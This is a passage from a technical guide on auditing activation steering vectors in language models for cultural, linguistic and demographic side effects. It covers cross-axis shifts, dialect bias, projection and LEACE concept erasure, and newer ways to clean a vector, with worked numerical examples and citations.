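Dang and colleagues also built steering vectors from half of their dilemmas, without naming any country. One vector ran from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Across the three models, steering along either axis also shifted answers along the other, by 72% to 81% as much as along the intended axis.

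Part of this may reflect real patterns, since the two axes correlate at 0.47 across countries in the survey data. The unintended movement also varied by setting. In Llama, it was 52% of the intended movement in legal dilemmas and 81% in workplace ones.

If a behavior vector affects one of these values, it may well affect others. A developer testing an anti-sycophancy vector should therefore include survey questions on topics such as religion and trust as well as respect for authority. Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination shifted two models in opposite political directions, so the developer should also repeat the survey on each model.

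A single direction may not be enough to represent a country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tried one fixed vector per country on Phi-4 and suggests that such a vector is a poor match for a target with six separate attributes. As with race, the developer should therefore compare a warmth vector with more than one direction per country.

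### Names, places, foods and holidays

The second test looks for cultural details that the prompt didn't ask for. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B creative writing prompts that named no country. They compared the sparse autoencoder features of each output with the average features for 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of outputs and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. England and Scotland had their own categories, so the total British share may be higher than 26.9%.

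The researchers summarized the countries' shares with a concentration index, which is 0 when all the shares are equal. It was 0.333 for the original prompts, 0.115 when the prompts named a country, and 0.051 when the researchers steered toward each country instead. The last two figures combine outputs aimed at all 22 countries, so much of the evenness comes from the choice of targets. The index can also stay the same when one dominant country replaces another. A developer who uses it should also report each country's share, and should measure the finished text with the unsteered model so that the vector doesn't directly affect the measurement.

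Counting details in the text is simpler. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) used 24 short story prompts and sampled each 30 times, for a total of 720 stories per condition. A developer could count names, cities, foods and holidays in a similar set, with an "unclear" category for names such as Maria that are common in many countries.

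Longer or warmer stories may simply contain more details. Suppose 90 of 720 unsteered stories mention a holiday, and 60 of those mention Christmas. With a warmth vector, 240 of 720 stories mention a holiday, and 180 of those mention Christmas. The share of all stories that mention Christmas rises from 8.3% to 25%, or 16.7 points. If Christmas had kept its two-thirds share of holiday stories, the rise would have been 13.9 points, so only the remaining 2.8 points come from Christmas's larger share of holiday stories.

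This is likely to happen with real vectors. Ong and colleagues found that a single trade-off between fuller and terser replies explained about 64% of the variation in the vectors' side effects.

The prompts also need checking for local words. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, was often enough to make a model answer for that culture. With multiple-choice versions, the model may decline to answer. Without cultural context, GPT-4o declined 64% of the study's questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

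### The same vector in other languages

In the third test, the developer runs the vector on translated prompts. A model can write in one language while assuming the culture of another, so translation alone doesn't test culture. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color pumpkins are, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The developer should therefore vary the language and the stated country separately.

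Steering a model toward a language doesn't reliably shift it toward the associated culture. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), language vectors raised accuracy on questions about local culture by at most 1.5 percentage points, and lowered it in some settings.

A vector computed in English may also work better for English speakers. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, steered models to judge whether an argument was logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion was believable. Their simplest method pulls each activation toward the average for valid or invalid arguments. They computed these averages in English, then tested English and nine other languages. The table gives accuracy before and after steering, in percent, and the change in the gap between English and the rest:

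| Model | English | Other nine languages | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 → 97.3 | 65.3 → 83.4 | 1 point |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 → 89.6 | 67.4 → 82.3 | 2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 → 87.4 | 57.6 → 77.0 | 9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 → 92.5 | 60.1 → 71.6 | 17 points |

Steering helped in every language, but in Mistral it also turned a small advantage for English into a large one. The classifier that chose which average to steer toward caused most of this increase. The researchers had trained it only on English. When it chose correctly, steering worked almost perfectly in every language. A developer who uses conditional steering should check both the condition and the vector in each language.

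The behavior itself may have a different direction in each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) examines the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's normal assistant persona from characters it plays. The researchers computed this direction in 31 languages from translated prompts. Its cosine similarity with the English version ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish and averaged 0.743.

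Noise explains little of the low figure for Swahili, 0.378. Two separate English versions had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili versions 0.886, and correcting for this would raise the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. Translation errors could still explain some of it, since no native speakers checked the prompts. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, although Chinese was an exception at 0.62.

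These differences in direction had fairly small effects on behavior. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant persona in nine languages, using each language's own direction instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 points. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that refusal directions were roughly parallel in 14 languages. A low cosine is a reason to test a language, but it doesn't show that the vector will fail in that language.

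Steering strength may also need to vary by language. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) found that large English vectors could garble text in languages with little training data. Yoo and colleagues scaled the strength to the typical length of activations in each language. If a company plans to use the same strength for all users, the developer should test it in each language.

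Translated prompts also make some cultural changes easy to count. German, for example, has a formal and an informal word for "you". If a warmth vector makes a bank's assistant switch from "Sie" to "du", some customers will find it friendly and others rude. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts the prompts on which a model agrees with the user in one of six languages but not in the other five, which is a useful measure for an anti-sycophancy vector.

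### Judging speakers of different dialects

Cultural assumptions can also vary within a language. In a matched-guise experiment, people hear the same passage in two accents and then judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models as matched-guise probing in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They showed five models texts in African American English and Standard American English, and measured how strongly each model associated the writers with traits. Cyberey and colleagues used a dialect difference to build a race vector, but this test only changes the dialect of the prompt.

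To test a steering vector, the developer compares the model's probabilities for a trait word after the African American English and standard English versions of a text, with and without steering. Suppose that without steering, the probability of "lazy" is 0.02 after the African American English version and 0.01 after the standard one, so the log of their ratio is 0.69. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.01, the log ratio rises to 1.10, an increase of 0.41. The developer averages this change over many texts and traits.

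Hofmann and colleagues used two kinds of text. In the first, each pair of texts says the same thing in two dialects, so a difference in judgment must come from the dialect. In the second, the meanings differ, because topics also vary with dialect in real life and leaving out that variation could understate the harm. For a steering audit, the matched texts are better for finding the cause of a gap, while the unmatched texts are closer to what users will write.

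*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds more bias when models rate matching tweets together than when they rate them separately. Separate rating is closer to what an assistant does when it answers one customer at a time, and rating together is closer to ranking job applicants.

Few dialects have ready-made texts for this test. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) starts from 260 pairs of tweets in African American and standard English, and adds versions in two Nigerian varieties for tests about housing. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, but they still reflect what the model learned about how Nigerians write, which may be a stereotype. A developer who expects Nigerian customers would do better to collect sentences from Nigerian writers.

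## Remove the association and check what is left

Suppose the output tests find that a warmth vector makes a model write about women more often when the prompt names nobody. The simplest repair is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction:

v′ = v − (v·d)d

Here d has length one, and v·d measures how far v extends along it. The developer makes this edit once, before using the vector. It changes only what steering adds, so any information about gender already in the activations stays there.

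### What projection does to one vector

In the earlier numerical example, unbalanced examples produced the vector v = 0.98e + 0.5d. The later layers computed the score for "she" minus the score for "he" as r·h, where r = 0.1e + 1.0d.

Projection removes the whole 0.5d, whether it came from the examples or from the model itself, and leaves v′ = 0.98e. At strength 1, the output still moves by 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.10, because the later layers link warmth itself to "she". The table also shows how far each vector pushes along the model's warmth direction, b = 0.98e + 0.2d:

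| Vector | Movement in the output | Push along b |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced examples: 0.98e + 0.5d | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Balanced examples: 0.98e + 0.2d | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| After projection: 0.98e | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Overcorrected: 0.98e − 0.098d | 0 | 0.94 |

Removing the last 0.10 requires a vector that leans slightly toward the male end. An association test could flag that vector even though it leaves this output unchanged. The vector would also shift an output that depends on d but not on e toward men. In a real model, the developer doesn't know r and has many outputs to get right at once.

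In practice, steering vectors can have similar effects without pointing the same way. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, such as autonomy and deference. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.086, but steering with different ones pushed the model toward the same kind of behavior.

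The result also depends on how well the developer has estimated d. If the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true gender direction, projecting it out of v leaves about 0.095 of the original 0.5, which nearly doubles the remaining movement in the output. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) warn that a direction found for a sensitive attribute may also carry correlated or unrelated information. If a gender direction contains some formality, projecting it out of a warmth vector will change how formal the replies are.

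Projecting out d suits a default shift better than a gap change, because an added vector can widen a gap even if it has no component along d.

### Several directions at once

An audit usually covers more than one attribute, and it should use at least two directions for each. Removing the directions one after another doesn't fully remove them all unless they are perpendicular. For example, suppose two race directions have a cosine similarity of 0.70, and the steering vector's part in their plane is (0.4, 0.2), with the first direction as the horizontal axis. Removing the first direction leaves (0, 0.2). Removing the second then gives (−0.10, 0.10), so the vector again has a component along the first, with the opposite sign.

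The developer can avoid this by removing everything in the space that the directions span:

v′ = v − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀv

The columns of D are the demographic directions. The formula has the same effect as making the directions perpendicular to each other and then subtracting each one.

Each additional direction removed can also weaken the target behavior. Suppose the warmth direction b has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of ten mutually perpendicular demographic directions. Removing one of them cuts the push along b by 0.2², or 4%, and removing all ten cuts it by 40%. To restore the original push, the developer has to multiply the steering strength by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which also magnifies every side effect that projection didn't remove.

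This drawback may explain a result from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, where forcing the trait directions to be perpendicular made steering much weaker. The paper suggests that removing the shared components pushes the directions outside the range of activations the model normally uses. If warmth and gender overlap in a model, removing all of the gender component from a warmth vector may make it worse at steering warmth.

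Sometimes the training examples make an association hard to remove. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. Making the two vectors perpendicular gave clearer results, but hardly any training examples were warm without also being sycophantic. Some of the texts seem to have shown both traits, although each was meant to show only one. The same could happen with warmth and gender if nearly every warm text is about a mother or a nurse, and projection would not supply the missing examples of warm men.

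### Concept erasure

Projection can remove a direction from the model's activations instead of from the steering vector. Researchers call this concept erasure when the aim is to ensure that an attribute can't be read from the activations. Concept erasure began with word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and found the main direction along which the pairs differed. They then set the component along that direction to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and left words like "mother" unchanged.

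One direction may not hold all the information about an attribute. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier used, and repeats until new classifiers fail. This can also remove a lot of unrelated information. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of this procedure to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. That removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method removed 17 dimensions.

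It relies on the fact that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a group from the activations if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation. If the averages are the same, every group gets the same score on average, and variation around that score can only increase the expected error under the usual convex measures. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference.

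Many edits satisfy the condition, including plain projection along the difference between two groups' averages. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)] d

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in an activation vary together.

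An example with two numbers shows how plain projection and LEACE differ. Suppose both numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the groups differ only in the average of the first. Plain projection sets the first number to zero, for an average squared change of 1. LEACE sets it to half of the second number, which is the best linear guess of the first that doesn't use the difference between the groups. This reduces the average squared change to 0.75. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection is the special case of LEACE in which the numbers have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation.

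Belrose and colleagues tested their method by having a classifier predict people's professions from short biographies. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognized the right profession, combined across professions. Erasing gender from BERT's representations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A linear classifier could still learn to treat women and men in the same profession differently, even though it could no longer detect gender across the whole dataset.

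*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the attribute is associated with the task, an eraser that ignores the task must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave this kind of leftover, with the attribute still readable among examples that have the same task label.

The unbalanced warmth examples show how this happens. If half the texts are warm and half are cold, and 70% of the warm texts and 40% of the cold ones are female-coded, then about 64% of the female-coded texts are warm, compared with 33% of the male-coded ones. If warm texts score 1 point higher than cold ones along some direction, the female-coded texts average 0.30 points higher than the male-coded ones simply because a larger share of them are warm. To make the two averages equal while keeping warmth readable, the eraser has to make female-coded texts score an average of 0.30 points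 lower than male-coded texts that are equally warm.

A demographic direction d estimated from those texts also contains some warmth, so projecting it out would weaken the target behavior. The developer should estimate d from texts that differ only in group, or from a set in which both groups are equally warm.

He and colleagues tested their account on image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs and a set of chest X-rays. Their alternative to LEACE equalizes the groups' averages separately within each task label. On the X-rays, it restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. They did not test language models.

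### Why passing an erasure test says little about a steering vector

Training a classifier to detect gender in the steered activations can't show whether a repaired steering vector still carries a gender association. Steering adds the same αv to every activation at the chosen layer, so the difference between the groups' averages stays the same. A newly trained linear classifier will be exactly as accurate as before, whatever v is. Even if v were the gender direction itself, only the classifier's threshold would change.

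The model's later layers can't adjust in this way, because training fixed their weights on unsteered activations. If v moves every activation toward the female end, those layers process every text as if it were more female-coded, and the model refers to the nurse in a story as "she" more often. A vector can therefore cause a large default shift without changing a gender classifier's accuracy.

Erasing gender with LEACE also doesn't guarantee that steering adds nothing along d. If LEACE runs before the developer adds the vector at the same layer, the vector adds its own gender component afterwards. If LEACE runs after the vector is added, steering can still shift the activation along d. In the two-number example, a vector that raises only the second number by 1 has no component along d, but LEACE sets the first number to half of the second, so the edited activation ends up 0.5 higher along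 d than it would without steering. Gender is still unreadable from the activations at that layer, but later layers may well process the extra 0.5 as a sign of a woman. Plain projection of the vector at least guarantees that steering adds nothing along d.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to compute the averages. The later layers are nonlinear and may detect group information that no linear classifier can.

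### Bias that survives removal

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested what was left after the 2016 method had removed the gender direction from word embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 99.9% of the time before removal and 92.5% after.

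They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Removing the direction lowered its accuracy only from 98.25% to 88.88%. It changed how close "nurse" was to "she", but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In association tests, women's names were still associated with family and the arts, and men's names with careers and math.

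Some of this clustering would exist without any stereotype, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. The researchers also chose the most biased words, which should be the easiest to sort. Still, their experiments are a good reason not to judge a repair only by whether it removed a direction. A warmth vector with no component along "she minus he" may still push a model toward caregiving, family and other topics the model associates with women.

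### When removal makes the outputs worse

*Fair on the Surface?*, the recommender study from August 2026, measured what happens to a language model's decisions when researchers project out a gender direction. Each model received a list of movies or books that a user liked and had to recommend ten more. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they included "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man".

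The researchers compared the two lists of recommendations with a score that is 0 for identical lists, approaches 1 as they diverge, and gives more weight to the top of each list. They measured the internal difference as one minus the cosine similarity of the paired activations, averaged over four depths in the model. They then projected the gender direction out of the five layers that best separated the two kinds of prompt, but only while the model read the prompt.

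| Model and data | Internal difference | Difference between the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, movies | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, movies | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The internal difference shrank in all three cases, by a factor of about 1.7 to 8, but the lists became less alike. (The paper's summary covers six conditions, but the steered results for the other three are estimates, not measurements.)

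This is strong evidence that a smaller internal difference doesn't guarantee more equal treatment, but weaker evidence that removing gender made the models more sexist. The score measures how much two lists differ, not whether the difference follows a stereotype. Editing five layers may have made the recommendations less stable, so that any small change to the prompt would produce a different list. Projecting out a random direction could have tested this, but the paper reports no such run. Belrose and colleagues did include such a control when they erased part-of-speech information from every layer of language models. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, removing random directions left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while LEACE raised it to 1.73, which makes it much clearer that the erased information mattered.

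The recommender study also edited the activations, which removes gender information the model would otherwise have used. Removing d from a warmth vector is a much milder change, and the study doesn't show that it would have the same effect.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that erasing a group from the activations could backfire. The researchers asked Llama 3 models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", and counted how often the models paired "black" with weapons, guilt or negative traits. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model did so 64.1% of the time, and the chat version 91.4%. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked openly whether the model agreed with such associations. The base model then gave biased answers 49.6% of the time, and the chat model 8.1%.

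Sun and colleagues argue that the word pairing doesn't trigger the chat model's safeguards because the model doesn't represent it as a question about race. In the smaller 8-billion-parameter models, they found that the chat version represented "black" and "white" in these prompts mostly as colors, while the base version represented them about equally as colors and races. Replacing the two words with typically Black and white first names reduced the large chat model's rate of biased pairings to 38.5%.

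One test of the explanation was to make the small chat model more aware of race. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the text "Race: black and white" cut biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial terms reduced biased pairings more, to 42.4%.

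Fine-tuning only the early layers lowered open agreement with the stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ's questions about race from 46.5% to 26.4%. It also raised the share of replies that gave no clear answer from 0.7% to 3.7%. Fine-tuning the late layers raised that share to 17.4%, so some of the improvement from late-layer tuning may come from the model not answering.

One obvious weakness of the word-pairing result is that a model that reads "black" as a color might pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased anyway, because a reader could reasonably take it as racial. They tested only these two ambiguous words, in one family of models, and a Black customer's name on a complaint letter is not ambiguous in the same way. Still, the study shows that some safeguards may depend on the model representing race.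 Erasing race from the activations could weaken those safeguards, while editing only the warmth vector leaves the model's representation of race in place.

### Other ways to clean up a vector

Projection requires the developer to know which direction to remove. Three newer methods try to find or avoid unwanted components in other ways.

Contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses examples of several behaviors or concepts instead of two opposites. It centers all the activations on the average of the classes, then looks for directions w that make this quantity large:

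average of (w·h)² over the target class − r × average of (w·h)² over the other classes

The setting r controls how heavily the method penalizes variation in the other classes. The method keeps the best few directions and discards the rest of the steering vector. If warm texts vary a lot along a direction and texts for other behaviors hardly vary, the direction is probably related to warmth. If all the classes vary equally along it, as they might for gender, it probably isn't.

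In the experiment with examples mostly from one topic, the new method lost 12% of its score, compared with 46% for the ordinary vector. It needed no topic labels, and its vector was almost perpendicular to the topic direction. Projecting out the known topic direction scored slightly higher, at 0.583 compared with 0.543 for the new method. If the developer can measure the unwanted direction well, removing it directly is probably the better choice.

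The method beat the other steering methods on all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general concepts, personality, emotion and truthfulness, but none measured how models treat demographic groups. The formula also suggests that if family anecdotes occur only in the warm texts, the method can't separate family from warmth and will keep both. It can remove demographic cues only if the other classes contain them too.

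In September 2026, Hiramatsu and colleagues instead split a vector into parts that someone can inspect. They matched each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtracted, which gave thousands of small difference vectors. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences. To find out what each feature did, they steered the model with it and had a language model describe how the replies changed.

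The developer can then project an unwanted component out of the original vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues tried this with a vector that was built from unsafe replies and also contained a component for declining requests. Removing that component at the earlier of the two layers they tested clearly changed the behavior of both models. At the later layer, the change was small in one model and not detectable in the other. The components they found concerned medical topics and safety, and they did not test demographic outcomes.

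With this method, a developer auditing for bias doesn't need to guess the association in advance. For example, one part of the warmth vector might turn out to make the model mention mothers. But in their main experiments, the researchers filtered out parts that seemed irrelevant to the positive examples, which could discard off-target associations. A developer looking for these should therefore read the descriptions of all 16 parts. Even then, gender could be spread thinly over several parts, so that no single one looks suspicious.

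In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) chose a vector by its measured effects instead of its direction. They generated short texts with the small model Gemma-2-2B while steering it with 50,000 different vectors, and used an autoencoder to measure how much each vector changed each of 16,384 features in those texts. They fitted a linear map to the results that predicts the effects of any vector, and used the map to construct a vector that increases a chosen feature with few side effects.

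Anthropic also found that the texts in which a feature is active don't always show what steering with it will do. One feature was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature was active only on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

The new method did best on seven of nine topics, such as London, weddings and anger. Its average score (task success multiplied by text coherence) was 0.36, compared with 0.22 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.13 for adding the feature itself. In principle, this approach could deal with side effects that come from the later layers, since it measures what the steered model writes. It could find something like the overcorrected vector in the numerical example by choosing one that increases warmth but leaves the features for women and men unchanged.

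Nobody has shown that it does. Chalnev and colleagues measured no demographic outcomes. Their main tests used 32-token continuations of "I think" from a model without chat training. The method can control only what the autoencoder has features for, and Tripathy and Buckmann found no recognizable race feature in theirs.

No study has tested any of these three methods for demographic effects, so a developer who uses one for this purpose is running the first experiment. The studies that measured demographic outcomes, on recommendations, biographies and word pairing, edited activations or weights. None of them removed a demographic direction from a vector for an ordinary behavior and then checked how the model treated people.

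### The order of repair

The developer should rebalance the examples before projecting, because rebalancing can cancel cues whose directions the developer never measured. A real imbalance rarely consists of gender alone. Texts about women may also mention different jobs, hobbies and relatives. The numerical example doesn't show this benefit because its only imbalance is gender, so projecting the unbalanced vector gives the same 0.98e as projecting the balanced one. Rebalancing also need not weaken the target behavior, while projection often does.

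If the association remains after rebalancing, the developer can project out the demographic directions that caused concern, removing as few as possible and all of them at once. A useful control is a second copy of the original vector with the same number of unrelated directions projected out, chosen so that it loses about as much length. If both versions reduce the side effect equally, little of the reduction is specific to the demographic directions.

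The next step is to repeat the output tests after adjusting the steering strength so that the target behavior is as strong as before. Without this adjustment, a repair can appear to work just because it weakened the vector. In the customer-service example, the original vector raised the average warmth of replies by 1.45 points and widened the gap between the groups by 0.7. Suppose that after projection, at the same strength, warmth rises by 1.0 and the gap widens by 0.5. If both effects grow in proportion to the strength, restoring the 1.45-point increase in warmth will widen the gap by 0.725, slightly more than before the repair.

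The new tests need fresh prompts and should cover every group again, because removing a gender direction can also change how the vector affects associations with age or race. If the developer has raised the steering strength, the model is also more likely to produce broken text.

If the association remains too large at equal warmth, further projection is unlikely to be worthwhile. The developer can try a vector from a different set of examples, one of the newer methods, or an instruction in the prompt, and test each the same way. Fine-tuning is also an option, but it takes more work and can change much more than the target behavior. If every method that makes the replies equally warm also widens the gap, the developer has to accept less warmth or use a different model.
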